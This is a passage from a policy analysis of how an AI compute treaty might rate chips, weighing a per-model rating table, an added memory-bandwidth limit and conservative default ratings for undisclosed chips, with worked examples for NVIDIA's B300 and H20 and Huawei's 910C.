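The treaty could list a rating for every model of chip instead of leaving each owner to apply the formula. This would settle disputes over data sheets. NVIDIA's data sheet for an eight-chip B300 system implies a TPP of 54,000 per chip, but an NVIDIA engineering article lists the chip at 15,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits, which is a TPP of 60,000. The cap allows 222 chips at the first rating and 200 at the second.

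A table would also let the parties correct a rating that turned out to be misleading without changing the formula for every other chip. But they would have to negotiate each entry, and makers of unusual chips would have the most at stake.

The 8-bit rating of Huawei's 910C is for integers. If the table used 8-bit H100e and accepted only floating-point speeds, each 910C would count as 0.38 H100e, and an owner could have 1,994 of them instead of 997. Huawei would have a hard time defending the 0.38 figure, since Zuo and colleagues describe 8-bit integers on the chip as comparable in efficiency to native 8-bit floating-point hardware. TPP avoids this dispute because the 910C's 16-bit speed gives the same TPP as its 8-bit integer speed.

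A table would probably hurt new chip companies, because their customers could not be sure how a chip would count until the parties had listed it. NVIDIA and AMD would gain, because their chips would be among the first entries.

#### Several limits at once

A second limit on memory bandwidth would close the largest gap in the example, the H20's eightfold advantage. It would also affect chips that were not designed to get around a rule. Huawei's 910C has 1.26 times as much bandwidth for its TPP as the H100, so its buyers would lose about a fifth of their allowance, while buyers of H100s or B300s would lose nothing.

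The parties could raise the bandwidth limit by 26% to allow all 997 of the 910Cs, but the number of H20s allowed would then rise from 635 to 797. Any fixed ratio between the two limits favors chips with the same ratio, and if the parties base it on the H100, most of those chips will be NVIDIA's. Makers of chips that keep the whole model in on-chip memory would also benefit, unless the bandwidth limit covered that memory as well as DRAM.

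More limits would leave less room for substitution but would require more measurements and more negotiation. Memory bandwidth is worth limiting despite this extra work because the possible gain is so large. A third limit, on 4-bit speed, would add little because a TPP cap already restricts 4-bit speed to twice the H100s' 8-bit speed.

#### Conservative ratings for unknown chips

Some chips have no public data sheet, and a government might build its own in secret. Inspectors could assume that such a chip matches the best known design in TPP for its size until the owner proves otherwise. If each of the B300's two dies is as large as a single exposure allows, the chip has a TPP of about 31 per square millimeter of logic. An unknown chip with 800 mm² of logic would then count as about 25,000, and the cap would allow about 480 of them. If the true TPP were 12,000, the owner could double the number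 allowed by disclosing the design.

The Bureau of Industry and Security already applies a presumption like this to chip factories, and makes it harder for designers in some countries to overcome. A treaty could hardly treat those countries differently, because they would have to sign it. It would need the same standard of proof for everyone.

The default rating has to be at least as high as the best chip's rating. Otherwise, makers of chips rated above the default would have the most to gain from withholding their specifications. The parties would need to raise the default as designs improved. Companies that use older manufacturing processes, including many in China, would lose most from a high default because their chips' real ratings are furthest below it. They could avoid the loss by publishing their specifications, but a government that regards its chips as military secrets might prefer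 the smaller allowance.
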